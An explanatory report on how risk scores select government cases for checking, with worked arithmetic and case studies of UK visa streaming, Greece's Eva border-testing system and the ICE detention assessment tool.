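# Algorithms that advise officials: how risk scores decide which cases get checked

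## How a risk score becomes a list of cases to check

A risk score is a statistical model's estimate of how likely a case is to have a problem, or how costly that problem would be. The case can be a tax return, a visa application, a benefit claim, a restaurant or a call to a child protection hotline. Public bodies have many more cases than they can check, and their capacity, meaning the number of cases staff can examine in a given period, is often a small fraction of the total. Risk scores are one way to choose the cases where problems seem most likely.

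Risk scores have much of their effect during case selection, the choice of which cases an official will examine, which happens before anyone decides a case on its merits. The rules leave officials some discretion, or freedom to choose cases or outcomes, and a ranked list replaces part of it. Some systems also issue a recommendation, an explicit suggested action such as "inspect" or "detain", and an official who departs from it makes an override. Governments tend to stress that a person makes the final decision, but this is true only of the cases that officials examine.

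### From past records to a work list

Someone has to choose what the model should predict. A benefits office might want to find fraud, any overpayment, or only overpayments large enough to be worth recovering. The order of cases also depends on whether they are ranked by likelihood of error or by expected loss. A claim with a 5 percent chance of a $20,000 error has an expected loss of $1,000, while a claim with a 50 percent chance of a $500 error has an expected loss of $250. Ranking by likelihood puts the second claim first, even though its expected loss is a quarter as large.

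Analysts then collect past cases that somebody examined, along with the results, and fit a model that predicts the result from facts the office knew before the examination. The model gives every new case a score. The office sorts the cases from the highest score to the lowest and checks as many from the top as it has capacity for that day or year.

Small technical choices can reorder the list. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) ranks massage businesses by the likelihood that they are illicit, using data on people's movements. The model scores each business every week, so the researchers had to combine the weekly scores into one. They compared using the peak, the average and the lowest score. Ranking by the peak means that one suspicious week can bring an inspector, while a business ranks high by its lowest score only if it looks suspicious every week. In their test, the top 10 percent of businesses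 included 52.8 percent of the known illicit ones, 5.3 times what random inspection would find. The researchers mixed about 170 known illicit businesses with some 16,000 whose status nobody had established, so the test shows how well the model finds businesses like those already caught.

A model fitted to past findings can also miss problems that leave no trace in the records. *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* (2026) replays 9,505 food inspections from Santa Clara County, California, under a budget that allows 30 percent of them. A simple score that gives past violations less weight as they age found major violations 69 days sooner than inspecting in date order, but it flagged none of the eight closures for vermin in advance. A trigger based on live consumer reviews flagged seven of the eight, four of them only on the day of the closure, though eight cases is a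 very small sample.

### Ten thousand claims and five hundred checks

Suppose an office receives 10,000 benefit claims in a year, 300 of them are irregular, and the staff can check 500. If they pick the 500 at random, they will find about 15 irregular claims, because 3 percent of all claims are irregular. Now suppose they instead check the 500 claims that a model ranks highest, and one in five is irregular. Their hit rate, the share of checked cases in which they find a problem, is then 20 percent.

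| | 500 claims picked by lot | Top 500 on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular claims found | about 15 | 100 |
| Hit rate | about 3% | 20% |
| Honest claimants checked | about 485 | 400 |
| Irregular claims nobody examined | about 285 | 200 |

This is a good model by most standards. It finds nearly seven times as many irregular claims for the same work. But using it also means investigating 400 people who did nothing wrong and missing two thirds of the irregular claims. An office can put any of these numbers in its annual report. The hit rate is the easiest to make look good because it depends on how far down the ranking the office checks, and an office judged on its hit rate alone would do better to check fewer claims. If the next 500 claims on the ranking had a hit rate of 8 percent, doubling the staff would raise the number of irregular claims found from 100 to 140 but lower the hit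 rate from 20 to 14 percent.

If the cutoff falls just after claim 500, staff are certain to check that claim and leave claim 501 alone, even if their scores are almost identical. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) formalizes this for the allocation of scarce goods such as housing. In its hierarchical scheme, an agency serves ranked categories in order until the budget runs out. Everyone in a category above the cutoff is certain to get the good, and people in categories below it have no chance. In the category where the money runs out, each person's chance is the remaining budget divided by the number of people in that category. New arrivals high in the ranking push others below the cutoff, but new arrivals at the bottom don't affect anyone above them.

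Moon and Guha's main finding is that when groups are spread unevenly over the ranking and the budget is tiny, a gap between them that looks small in percentage points can be large as a ratio. If 40 percent of one group and 1 percent of another get housing, the gap is 39 points and the ratio is 40 to 1. If each group then gets one more percentage point, the gap stays at 39 but the ratio falls to about 20 to 1. Their example uses shelter counts from a large North American city, where families rank above single adults and refugees more often belong to families. With enough housing for 5 percent of people in shelters, 5.5 percent of refugees and 4.4 percent of other residents would get a place. An official sees a gap of about one point, but a non-refugee in the queue sees that refugees have a 26 percent better chance (the paper's figure). Giving each category a weighted share of the places, instead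 of serving families first, cuts that advantage to 13 percent.

The example is simplified, with two categories, one round of allocation and weights that the researchers picked arbitrarily. It also deals with a benefit, whereas a fraud check is a burden, so an honest claimant is better off below the line. But the same arithmetic applies. If one group of honest claimants ranks slightly higher than another and officials can check only a few cases, nearly all the checks can fall on that group.

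### What the office cannot see

At the end of the year the office knows the truth about the 500 claims it checked, but not about the other 9,500. We know that it missed 200 only because the example set the total at 300, a number no real office has. This gap in the data, where outcomes are known only for cases someone examined, is called selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalizing the problem in machine learning. It notes that medical statisticians had long studied a closely related problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists child welfare, financial auditing and policing among the fields where the selective labels problem occurs.

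Selective labels make it hard even to tell whether a new model beats the old one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from his time consulting for a microlending company. He could check whether borrowers repaid loans that officers had approved and the model would have refused, but he had no repayment data for applications that officers had refused and the model would have approved, because those loans were never made.

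The benefits office would have the same problem. Suppose a new model picks 500 of last year's claims. Staff checked 300 of them and found 60 irregular, but did not check the other 200. If none of those 200 was irregular, the new model's hit rate is 60 in 500, or 12 percent. If all of them were, it is 260 in 500, or 52 percent. The old model's hit rate was 20 percent, so the office cannot tell from its records which model is better without further assumptions or checks.

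The trouble compounds when the office refits its model each year on the cases the last model selected. That is a feedback loop, a process in which a model's past selections produce the data that shape its next selections. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyzed a bare version of it. One police officer covers two areas, A and B. Picture an urn with red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the officer to the area of that color. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same color goes into the urn. With n_A red balls, n_B black balls and true crime rates λ_A and λ_B, the chance that the next ball added is red is

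n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B).

An area therefore gains balls both because it has crime and because it already has balls. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the urn settles at a random split that depends on the balls it started with. If it started with one ball of each color, every split is equally likely. If the rates are 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, B's share of the balls approaches 100 percent. Sending the officer to a randomly chosen area each day avoids the problem, since the findings then reflect the true rates.

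Information from outside the loop helps a good deal. Ensign and colleagues also model crimes that residents report, whether or not an officer is there. With the 10 and 11 percent rates, area A's proper share of the patrols is 47.6 percent. Their formula gives it 46.4 percent when reported and discovered crimes carry equal weight, and 37.6 percent when reports carry a tenth of the weight. Real systems use more than a running count for each area, which may weaken the effect. But area A in the urn keeps some chance of a visit as long as any red balls remain, while a claim below the line on a ranked list has none. Benefit irregularities also rarely have a victim who would report them.

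The usual remedy is the random check, in which staff examine cases drawn by lot to learn about those the model would not select. Our office could give up the last 50 places on its ranked list and fill them by lot from all the claims. If those places have a hit rate no better than the list's average, the office can expect to lose at most ten finds and gain one or two. That loss is small, but the checks also provide little information. With 3 percent of claims irregular, 50 random checks would turn up no irregular claim in about one year out of five. An office therefore has to pool several years of checks or use a larger sample. The US Internal Revenue Service uses a larger sample, with more than 12,000 research audits in each year that *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) covers.

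### Selecting, grading and recommending

An office can use a score to decide whether anyone examines a case, as in the example so far. It can also use the score to decide how much attention a case gets. For example, it might check all 500 claims but give the top 50 to a senior investigator for two days each and the rest to a clerk for twenty minutes each. British visa officers similarly gave some applications a closer look than others. The senior investigator will find problems that the clerk doesn't have time to find, so the high scores will look more accurate than they are. A system can also recommend an outcome, by attaching "stop payment" to a claim that an official is already handling.

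Official descriptions often omit which of these is happening. In November 2025 the Canadian government published a register of the artificial intelligence systems in its federal departments, and Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read all 409 entries for *Bureaucratic Silences*. About 86 percent of the systems are for government employees. Das and colleagues distinguish systems that supply information, predictive systems that estimate a risk, prescriptive systems that suggest or route an action, and systems that automate paperwork. One predictive system, at the Canada Border Services Agency, scores low-value courier packages for risk.

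Many entries describe tools that flag cases. The researchers write that these tools "decide what deserves attention" but do not settle outcomes. Their clearest example is Fuzzy Search, a border agency tool that matches names across 28 banks of personal data and produces ranked matches and security flags. Das and colleagues could not tell from its entry whether a flag is an advisory cue, a mandatory trigger for screening or an informal rule of thumb. If the flag is mandatory, the software determines who gets screened, and the officer has discretion only afterwards. If it is advisory, a busy officer may let the traveler through without screening.

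Das and colleagues studied only the descriptions, and did not watch officers at work or interview them. Border staff may have clear instructions that the register omits, but a member of the public cannot learn from the register how much a flag counts.

### Agreement is a poor measure of influence

Where a system does recommend an outcome, the rate at which staff follow it means little by itself, though officials and critics often quote it. Staff often would have chosen the same action without seeing the recommendation. In a hypothetical northern office, officers follow the model's recommendation in 90 of 100 cases, but they also chose the recommended action in 88 of 100 similar cases where the model ran and nobody saw its output. In a southern office, officers follow the advice in only 60 of 100 cases, but they would have matched it in just 35 without seeing it. The advice therefore changed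 about 2 decisions per 100 in the north and 25 in the south.

These are net figures, since a few officers may move away from the advice while others move toward it. Measuring them requires a comparison group because, as D'Amour points out, nobody can observe how an official who saw the advice would have decided the same case without it. Researchers therefore show the advice in some randomly chosen cases and withhold it in the others.

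*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a recommendation changed a judge's bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. At bail hearings, the judge either releases an arrested person on a signature or demands cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in 948 randomly chosen cases and did not see it in 943. Decisions matched it in 75.5 percent of the cases where the judge saw it and in 69.9 percent of the cases where the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, and most of the agreement would have occurred without it.

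By the paper's counts, when the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43 percent of cases without seeing the advice and 52 percent with it. When the tool recommended a signature, the judge imposed cash bail in 15 percent of cases without the advice and 11 percent with it. These shifts nearly cancelled out, so the overall share of people facing cash bail stayed at about a quarter. The total alone would therefore not show that the tool had changed decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in how well the judge distinguished people who would offend or miss court from people who would not.

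Other courts seem to be similar. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviewed the research on risk assessment in criminal justice and concluded that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But a bail hearing takes place whatever the tool recommends, whereas a ranked list determines which cases are examined at all. The list's effect should therefore be judged against the cases that staff would have picked themselves. If the claims officers would have chosen 80 of the model's 500 claims unaided, the ranking changed 420 checks, even if the officers made every later decision without the model's influence.

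### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when available evidence shows it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favor of one's own judgment, sometimes despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured both among 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of them 25 or younger with some university education.

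Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst, with a note on how thoroughly that source had been trained and tested. The suggestion could be right or wrong, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The main comparison used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could verify the answer by eye. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0 percent. Those shares appear to include trials in which the advice was right. In trials with wrong advice only, the predicted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and familiarity with AI.

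The result for aversion is harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. The random design implies that about half the advice was correct, so cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct suggestions. More likely, the count includes people who already had the right answer and kept it. The researchers concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the advice from confidence in a first answer.

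The finding on automation bias is more robust, though it does not show that military training was the cause. The cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. Unlike the cadets, a claims officer has minutes or hours for a file and may handle hundreds a month. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when an aid was almost always right. An officer whose list is wrong four times in five may well come to distrust it instead.

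The experiment tested only errors of commission, in which someone acts on bad advice, and could not test errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because no alert came. Errors of omission are more likely with a ranked list, because the 200 irregular claims below the cutoff reach the staff without a flag or not at all.

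## Sorting visa applicants and travellers in Britain and Greece

In 2015 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, was handling about 2.9 million visa applications a year and began sorting them with software before an officer considered them. Unlike the benefits office's ranked list, this "streaming tool" left no case unexamined. An officer still decided every application, but the tool changed how closely the officer looked at it. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) describes the tool in detail and gives two months of results. David Bolt was then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, and his staff visited the visa offices in Croydon, in south London, and Istanbul.

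### Green, amber and red

An applicant filled in an online form, gave fingerprints and handed in supporting documents. A clerk entered the application, and the streaming tool ran it through a decision tree, a branching series of yes/no questions. Managers told the inspectors that they fed the tool data on known immigration abuses, such as visitors breaking their visa conditions. *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) later confirmed that the tool also used nationality. Offices abroad could adapt the questions to local conditions, and staff updated them with intelligence and feedback from the officers who decided cases.

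Every application was rated green (low risk), amber (medium) or red (high). Amber and red applications got extra checks, which the Home Office calls enrichment. An officer might verify documents, check whether the applicant had followed the rules on earlier trips, phone an employer or interview the sponsor in Britain. Istanbul also had a "super green" category for people who had visited Britain before in similar circumstances, and staff one grade below the usual officers could decide those cases.

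The color also determined how quickly officers were expected to decide a case. In Croydon, the daily target for each officer was 75 green visit applications, 35 amber ones or 25 red ones. Officers in Istanbul averaged 137 decisions a day in late 2016, well above even their target of 100 for super green cases, although senior managers said that they had borrowed extra staff and that some people may have worked longer days. Bolt calculated that 137 decisions a day left just over three minutes for each. On a working day of the same length, Croydon's targets allowed about 6 minutes for a green case and 17 for a red one.

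| Color | Visit applications, Croydon, January and February 2017 | Issued | Refused | Daily target per officer | Time per case this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 75 | about 6 minutes |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81.1% | 18.9% | 35 | about 12 minutes |
| Red | 6,421 | 48.6% | 51.4% | 25 | about 17 minutes |

Supervision also depended on the color. An officer needed a manager's approval to issue a visa to a red applicant, and managers checked refusals of green applicants. No rule required a manager to review an individual decision that matched its color. Officers who issued a visa to a green applicant kept no copies of the documents, so a later reviewer had little evidence to examine.

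Formally, the color was a coarse risk score that officers were free to ignore. But the review rules treated granting a visa to an applicant rated red, or refusing one rated green, as a deviation, so the color also worked partly as a recommendation. An officer who agreed with the color could move straight to the next case.

### Did the color decide the outcome?

Bolt worried about confirmation bias, which he defined as an unconscious tendency to rely on evidence that supports the rating and neglect evidence against it. This bias overlaps with automation bias, but people can also be biased toward their own first impressions. He saw a risk that the tool's ratings would determine decisions in practice, especially for green cases, which officers processed fastest and managers checked least.

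His staff found some signs of this. Managers said the rating only indicated risk, but they appeared to use it to justify particular decisions when inspectors disputed them. Of 40 Croydon notes explaining why an officer had issued a visit visa, 25 were incomplete or generic, compared with none of 40 in Istanbul. In one amber case, the officer's note recorded extra checks that the Home Office later admitted nobody had done. This is good evidence that work was hurried at Croydon, which was badly short of managers, but weaker evidence that the color ratings caused the problems, since Istanbul also used them, though only from August 2016.

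The Home Office did not accept that streaming determined officers' decisions, replying that officers had to assess every application against the Immigration Rules, whatever its color. It also pointed to a review regime introduced in April 2017, with a daily random check that would include green applications where the officer had issued a visa. But Bolt had only warned of a risk, and had not said that the color decided every case.

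The Croydon figures count against the strong claim. Officers issued visas to nearly half of the red visit applicants, about 3,120 people, even though each of these visas needed a manager's approval. Including refusals of green applicants, more than 3,600 decisions went against the color. Croydon had five managers, so each would have had to check about 18 of these decisions every working day. For settlement applications, from people who wanted to live in Britain, officers issued visas in a larger share of red cases (72.22 percent) than amber ones (62.5 percent). But those percentages could come from as few as 13 out of 18 red cases and 5 out of 8 amber ones, so the difference may be due to chance.

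But the figures don't rule out a problem with the tool either. Officers refused red visit applicants 14 times as often as green ones, and there are at least three possible reasons. The tool may have been good at spotting weak applications, in which case the gap would appear even if no officer looked at the color. Officers may have trusted the color. Or they may have found more faults in red applications because they had three times as long to look and did extra checks. The refusal rates combine these effects, and to separate them the Home Office would have had to hide the color from officers in some randomly chosen cases, as researchers did with the recommendations made to the judge in Dane County.

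Croydon nearly ran such a test by accident when someone temporarily deleted one question from the tool, and some applications that would normally have been rated green were rated amber. The Home Office could have learned how much the amber rating and its extra checks changed the outcome by comparing refusal rates for those applications and similar ones rated green. Bolt's staff heard about the episode only as an example of extra work.

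### How refusals could feed later ratings

Inspectors disputed 11 of the 49 visit refusals they sampled on site at Croydon, and 5 of 50 in Istanbul. A delivery driver living in Israel, for example, had applied to join a trip that his employer, a large soft drinks company, was giving its staff. The officer refused him, partly for lack of evidence that the company could pay, although the Home Office had already contacted the company and confirmed his account. He had missed the trip by the time the Home Office reversed the decision. His employer then declined to pay for another, so the Home Office refused him again. Bolt objected that this second refusal would stay on the man's record and could count against him in future.

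The same thing can happen to a whole nationality. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two countries apply, and 50 in each group submit a forged document. Officers give the first group a quick check that catches 20 forgeries and the second group a thorough check that catches 40. The records then show forgery rates of 2 percent and 4 percent, although the true rate is 5 percent in both groups. If the ministry gives extra scrutiny to any nationality with a recorded rate above 3 percent, it will keep scrutinizing the second group and finding more forgeries there. This feedback loop can occur even if officers aren't prejudiced, although confirmation bias would make it stronger.

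In June 2020, two campaign groups made this argument in court papers asking the High Court to declare the tool unlawful. They were the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and Foxglove, which brings legal cases about technology. According to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), JCWI argued that the tool directly discriminated on grounds of race by taking account of nationality, in breach of the Equality Act 2010. It also argued that the tool was irrational, because applicants from "suspect" countries were more likely to be refused and officials then used those refusals to keep the countries on the list. JCWI also said the tool encouraged confirmation bias.

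No judge ruled on the legal challenge. On August 3 the government's lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool, and it did so from August 7 (Trendall, 2020, *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*). JCWI's legal policy director said in a statement carried by EIN, an immigration law news service, that the Home Office had effectively conceded the claim. The Home Office rejected the charge of racial discrimination, according to HuffPost UK.

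British equality law lets a minister authorize closer scrutiny of some nationalities, and Neal notes that such an authorization was in force while the tool was in use. A court would probably have had to decide how far that authorization reached. Computer Weekly (2020) reported that the case did lead to a promise to redesign the process by October 30, 2020, with assessments of its effects on equality and data protection.

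### The replacement

The interim system that began in August 2020 was much simpler. A clerk read each form and looked for four things:

- recent travel to Britain or Ireland, or recent residence in the European Economic Area or the Schengen zone
- a trip costing no more than a tenth of the applicant's yearly income
- two years of employment, either the applicant's or a financial sponsor's
- a planned stay of less than a month

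An application with at least three of these was "non-complex" and went to a junior officer. The rest were "complex" and went to a more senior one. Nationality was not on the list, but in October 2021 the Home Office reintroduced a list of nationalities that could get closer examination under a ministerial authorization. The next month it automated part of the sorting and named the system the Complexity Application Routing Solution, or CARS.

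Neal, who followed Bolt as Chief Inspector, examined CARS in the winter of 2022–23. It contained 41 risk profiles, covering 21 nationalities, that sent matching applications to the complex stream. Each profile combined nationality with other facts about the applicant, but the inspectors thought some were still too broad. One applied to people of a single nationality seeking six-month visas, and its justification was that about 6 percent of the people who matched it had claimed asylum after getting a visa. The profile didn't call for any particular extra check, so the inspectors struggled to see how it would deal with the risk.

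A Home Office manager, explaining why CARS was fairer, told Neal's staff that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue." This is hard to reconcile with the ministry's 2017 denial that the ratings influenced decisions. It is also an overstatement, because many applicants rated red at Croydon got visas.

The inspectors were more reassured about CARS. In 81 of 100 randomly chosen files, they saw no evidence that the routing had influenced the decision. In the other 19, the officer had written that they had taken the routing into account, which staff said was a standard sentence that managers expected them to include. Reading files is a weak test, because an officer with an unconscious bias would not write it down. The inspectors also judged that CARS had routed 96 of the 100 applications correctly, and that an officer should have moved three others later. This mostly shows that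 the system applied its own criteria properly, since an application can meet three of the four criteria and still come from someone who plans to stay for good.

How the Home Office organized the work may have mattered more than what officers believed. Junior officers told the inspectors that they either issued a visa or referred the case to a senior colleague. They had a target of 40 to 50 applications a day, and referred cases did not count toward it. A junior officer who referred a non-complex application because of doubts therefore fell behind on the target, whether or not they trusted CARS. The applicant also waited longer. Applicants all paid the same standard fee, but of the applications that Britain received on November 1, 2022, about 7 percent of non-complex ones took more than 15 working days, compared with 48 percent of complex ones and 66 percent of those that an officer moved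 from one stream to the other.

Staff also added their own rules. One office sent all applications from first-time travelers from Africa to a senior caseworker. This rule was not in the policy, and inspectors could not confirm that it was lawful. Staff also ignored non-complex results for applications from certain application centers. Even if a court makes a ministry withdraw a tool, officers may still bring similar suspicions to their later work.

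Neal concluded that CARS appeared to comply with equality law and generally sent work to the right grade of officer. He wanted the ministry to end the local practices and review its profiles on schedule, and it accepted all five of his recommendations, according to EIN's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration examines Home Office Visas* (2023).

The possible feedback loop remained after the redesign. A nationality could join the list because many of its citizens had claimed asylum in Britain, or because officers had often refused its applicants for deception, such as using false documents. Asylum claims do not depend on an officer's suspicion, but refusals for deception can, because suspicion can lead to a search that finds a forgery. In one week, the extra checks at Croydon found 80 to 100 forgeries, notably more than before CARS. Without random checks for comparison, nobody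 can say how much of that was due to good targeting.

### The missing record of who leaves

By 2024 the Home Office was sending a smaller share of visit applications through the complex stream. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of overstayers*, reports that 21.2 percent were complex between January 2024 and June 2025, compared with 42 percent on the single day in 2022 that Neal's staff counted. Some of the difference may come from the choice of day, but managers had told Neal that they meant to use the tool more boldly.

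The 2026 inspection also shows how little the ministry knows about whether CARS works. Overstaying is an obvious thing to predict, since visitors must leave before their visas run out, but the risk profiles contain no data on it because the records of who has left the country are too unreliable. The profiles rely instead on asylum claims by visa holders and on past refusals for deception. The Home Office has not published figures from its exit checks since 2020 and cannot produce a robust estimate of how many overstayers are in Britain. This is a severe case of selective labels, because the ministry often can't tell whether even the applicants it admitted went home.

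Bolt was Chief Inspector again during this inspection, and his successor, Tuckett, published the findings. As in 2017, the Home Office maintained that its sorting system was not a decision-making tool. Bolt agreed that the system made the work more efficient, but wrote that its routing affected how much scrutiny an application received. He added that some people would inevitably mistrust the system while its profiles stayed secret. The daily targets also remained a problem. To meet some of them, officers decided applications without asking for checks or interviews that might have given them relevant information.

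### A case-ranking tool and a watchlist

Much less is public about Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which the Home Office uses to prioritize and assess immigration cases. UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office* (2026) relies on the *Guardian* for its account of an October 2026 report that mentions IPIC, by the digital rights organization Open Rights Group. The group complains that officials have cited national security when refusing requests for information about the ministry's AI tools or redacting what they release. The Home Office replied that AI does not replace human decisions. That may well be true of IPIC, but it leaves open which facts move a case up the list and what staff do with the cases at the bottom.

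Border officers use Helios, another Home Office system, to search watchlist information that several agencies keep in separate systems (Biometric Update, *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors*, 2026). Helios matches records and does not predict anything. EU rules on passenger data likewise distinguish comparing names with databases from screening people against risk criteria. A match can still lead an officer to stop someone, so an error in a record can affect a traveller much as an error in a risk score can.

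In November 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, reprimanded the Home Office over Helios, which had replaced an earlier system on October 2, 2024. According to the regulator's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), a dedicated team had corrected errors in the earlier system in real time. Under Helios, only the agency that owned a record could correct it, and officers had no dedicated way to report a mistake. The Home Office also told officers to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the record that needed correcting. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer act on them.

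A temporary reporting form arrived more than a year later, on October 25, 2025. By March 2026, officers had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records.

It is less clear how many people this harmed. The regulator wrote in its summary that inaccurate information had led to people being wrongly detained for extra checks, but later wrote only that the failings could have done so. Nobody had complained to the Home Office. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Home Office Reprimanded After GDPR Failure at the Border* (2026) reports, the regulator thought this might be because the Home Office never told people the real reason they were stopped.

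### Testing travelers in Greece

Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, but could test only about one arriving household in six at the height of the season. From August to the start of November, it used a system called Eva to choose whom to test. Hamsa Bastani, Kimon Drakopoulos and colleagues, who included Eva's designers, described the system in *Nature* in 2021, in *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning*.

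Before arrival, travellers filled in a form giving their country and region of origin, age, sex, and date and place of entry. Eva grouped travellers into types. A type could be everyone from one country, or a narrower group if recent tests showed that region, age or sex made a real difference. For each type, Eva estimated the share of people who were infected but had no symptoms. When a type had few results, Eva moved the estimate closer to that for other travellers, so that one or two positive tests would not make a small group look high-risk.

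Eva then allocated the next day's tests within the capacity of each border post and the laboratories. Most went to the types with the highest estimated infection rates, but Eva reserved some for types with few test results. Suppose the laboratories have found 10 infections among 1,000 travelers from one region and none among 20 from another. Even if 3 percent of travelers from the second region were infected, 20 tests would find no infections more than half the time. A system that tested only where past results looked worst would stop testing travelers from the second region, and officials would not learn that their infection rate was higher.

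Eva avoided this by giving each type of traveller a score that combined its estimated infection rate with a bonus for uncertainty, which shrank as results came in. Results could take up to two days, so Eva also allowed for tests already under way. This stopped it from repeatedly allocating tests to the same unfamiliar type before the results came back. The tests prompted by the bonus partly served the purpose of random checks, but Eva directed them to the types whose infection rates were most uncertain.

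Bastani and colleagues estimate that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travelers without symptoms as the same number of random tests would have, so Greece would have needed 85 percent more random tests to match it. The advantage was larger on the busiest days and shrank in October, when fewer people arrived and tests were less scarce. Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies that chose travelers by their home country's published case, death or positive-test rates would have.

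Greece did not run a separate random testing program for comparison, so the researchers had to work out what one would have found. They gave each test result a weight equal to one divided by the chance that Eva would test that kind of traveler. Take a made-up example with 10,000 arrivals and 1,000 tests:

| | Arrivals | Tests | Infections found | Arrivals per test | Estimated infections among all arrivals |
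|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 2,000 | 800 | 16 | 2.5 | 40 |
| Type B | 8,000 | 200 | 1 | 40 | 40 |

Eva finds 17 infections. The weighted results imply 80 infections among all the arrivals, so 1,000 random tests would find about 8, roughly half as many as Eva. The calculation assumes that the tested travelers of each type resemble the untested ones. It can also be imprecise, because half of the estimated infections in this example come from a single positive result. The calculation would not be possible without the 200 tests on type B.

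Greece also had an easier problem than the Home Office. A laboratory test can show within days whether a traveler is infected, and the result does not depend on Eva's prediction, whereas a visa refusal is the judgment of an officer who may have seen the rating. The Home Office could still have borrowed the idea of setting aside a little capacity for learning. In early 2017, it could have picked 1 percent of Croydon's green applications at random and had officers spend as long on them as on red ones. That would have meant 136 longer checks over two months, or about 26 extra hours of work at the target pace. It would have shown how many forged documents the quick checks were missing, though the Home Office would still have needed reliable exit records to learn whether visitors went home on time.

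## Detention recommendations in US immigration enforcement

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, uses software called the Risk Classification Assessment. It recommends whether to detain someone, while the visa officers in Croydon got only a color and had to decide for themselves what to do. ICE first tried the software in Baltimore and Washington in July 2012, and by the end of January 2013 officers across the country had to complete the assessment for almost every adult they took into custody.

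Immigration detention is a civil measure that the Supreme Court has accepted as a way to stop people from absconding or harming others while the government decides whether to deport them. A detained person can often ask an immigration judge for release, but ICE's first decision often stands because the hearing isn't automatic, many people have no lawyer, and the judge doesn't see what the software recommended.

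ICE did not publish the tool's rules. Evans and Koulish describe them in *Manipulating Risk* (2020), using documents that they and their colleagues obtained through information requests and a lawsuit. Getting the documents took more than six years.

### From interview to recommendation

An officer first checks for vulnerabilities such as serious illness, pregnancy or sole care of a child. The software then determines whether the law requires detention, as it does for people with certain convictions or earlier deportation orders. It also rates the person's danger to the public and risk of fleeing, each as low, medium or high.

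Most of the danger rating comes from criminal records. Under the first set of rules, a minor offense added 2 points and a murder added 7, and many convictions counted for less as they got older. A charge of drunk driving or domestic violence added 7 points, even without a conviction. A total of 0 to 4 meant low danger, 5 to 11 medium, and 12 or more high.

The flight rating relied more on the interview. Having no stable address added 2 points, while having a spouse or child who was a US citizen subtracted 2. A total of −5 or lower meant a low rating, and 2 or higher meant a high one.

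For example, a man whom police stop for driving without a license (2 points) and who has a traffic conviction from three years ago (2 more) would have a danger score of 4, which is low. If he lives with his family (−1), has been at the same address for a year (−1), has a citizen child (−2) and has a work permit (−1), his flight score would be −5, also low. The tool would recommend releasing him, but it would not if he had one fewer of these ties.

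The other possible outputs were detention with bond, detention without bond, and "supervisor to determine", which is not a recommendation. Bond is money that a person pays to leave detention while the case continues. The software suggested an amount by adding the two scores and multiplying the sum by $1,000, so a danger score of 12 and a flight score of −4 gave $8,000.

The officer then agrees with the recommendation or explains why they disagree, and a supervisor makes the final decision. A supervisor who overrides the tool has to write a justification, but when the tool returns "supervisor to determine", the supervisor can choose either outcome without explaining it. Supervisors can look at the facts behind the ratings, but they don't have to.

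Shortly after the national launch, the tool recommended detention without bond in 47 percent of cases, detention with bond in 33 percent and release in 0.8 percent. It left the other 20 percent or so to supervisors. Across all cases, supervisors detained 76 percent without bond and 15 percent with bond, and released 10 percent. The tool was meant to limit detention to people who posed a risk, but staff used their discretion mainly to be stricter than it advised.

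### Changing the advice to match the decisions

In February 2013, supervisors were overriding a quarter of the recommendations. Some overrides reflected local policy. For example, certain field offices detained anyone with a drunk-driving arrest, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. ICE mostly responded by changing the tool to match the offices' practices rather than telling the offices to follow it. According to a memo about the January 2014 revision, the changes would bring recommendations closer to the decisions staff were making, so supervisors would need fewer overrides.

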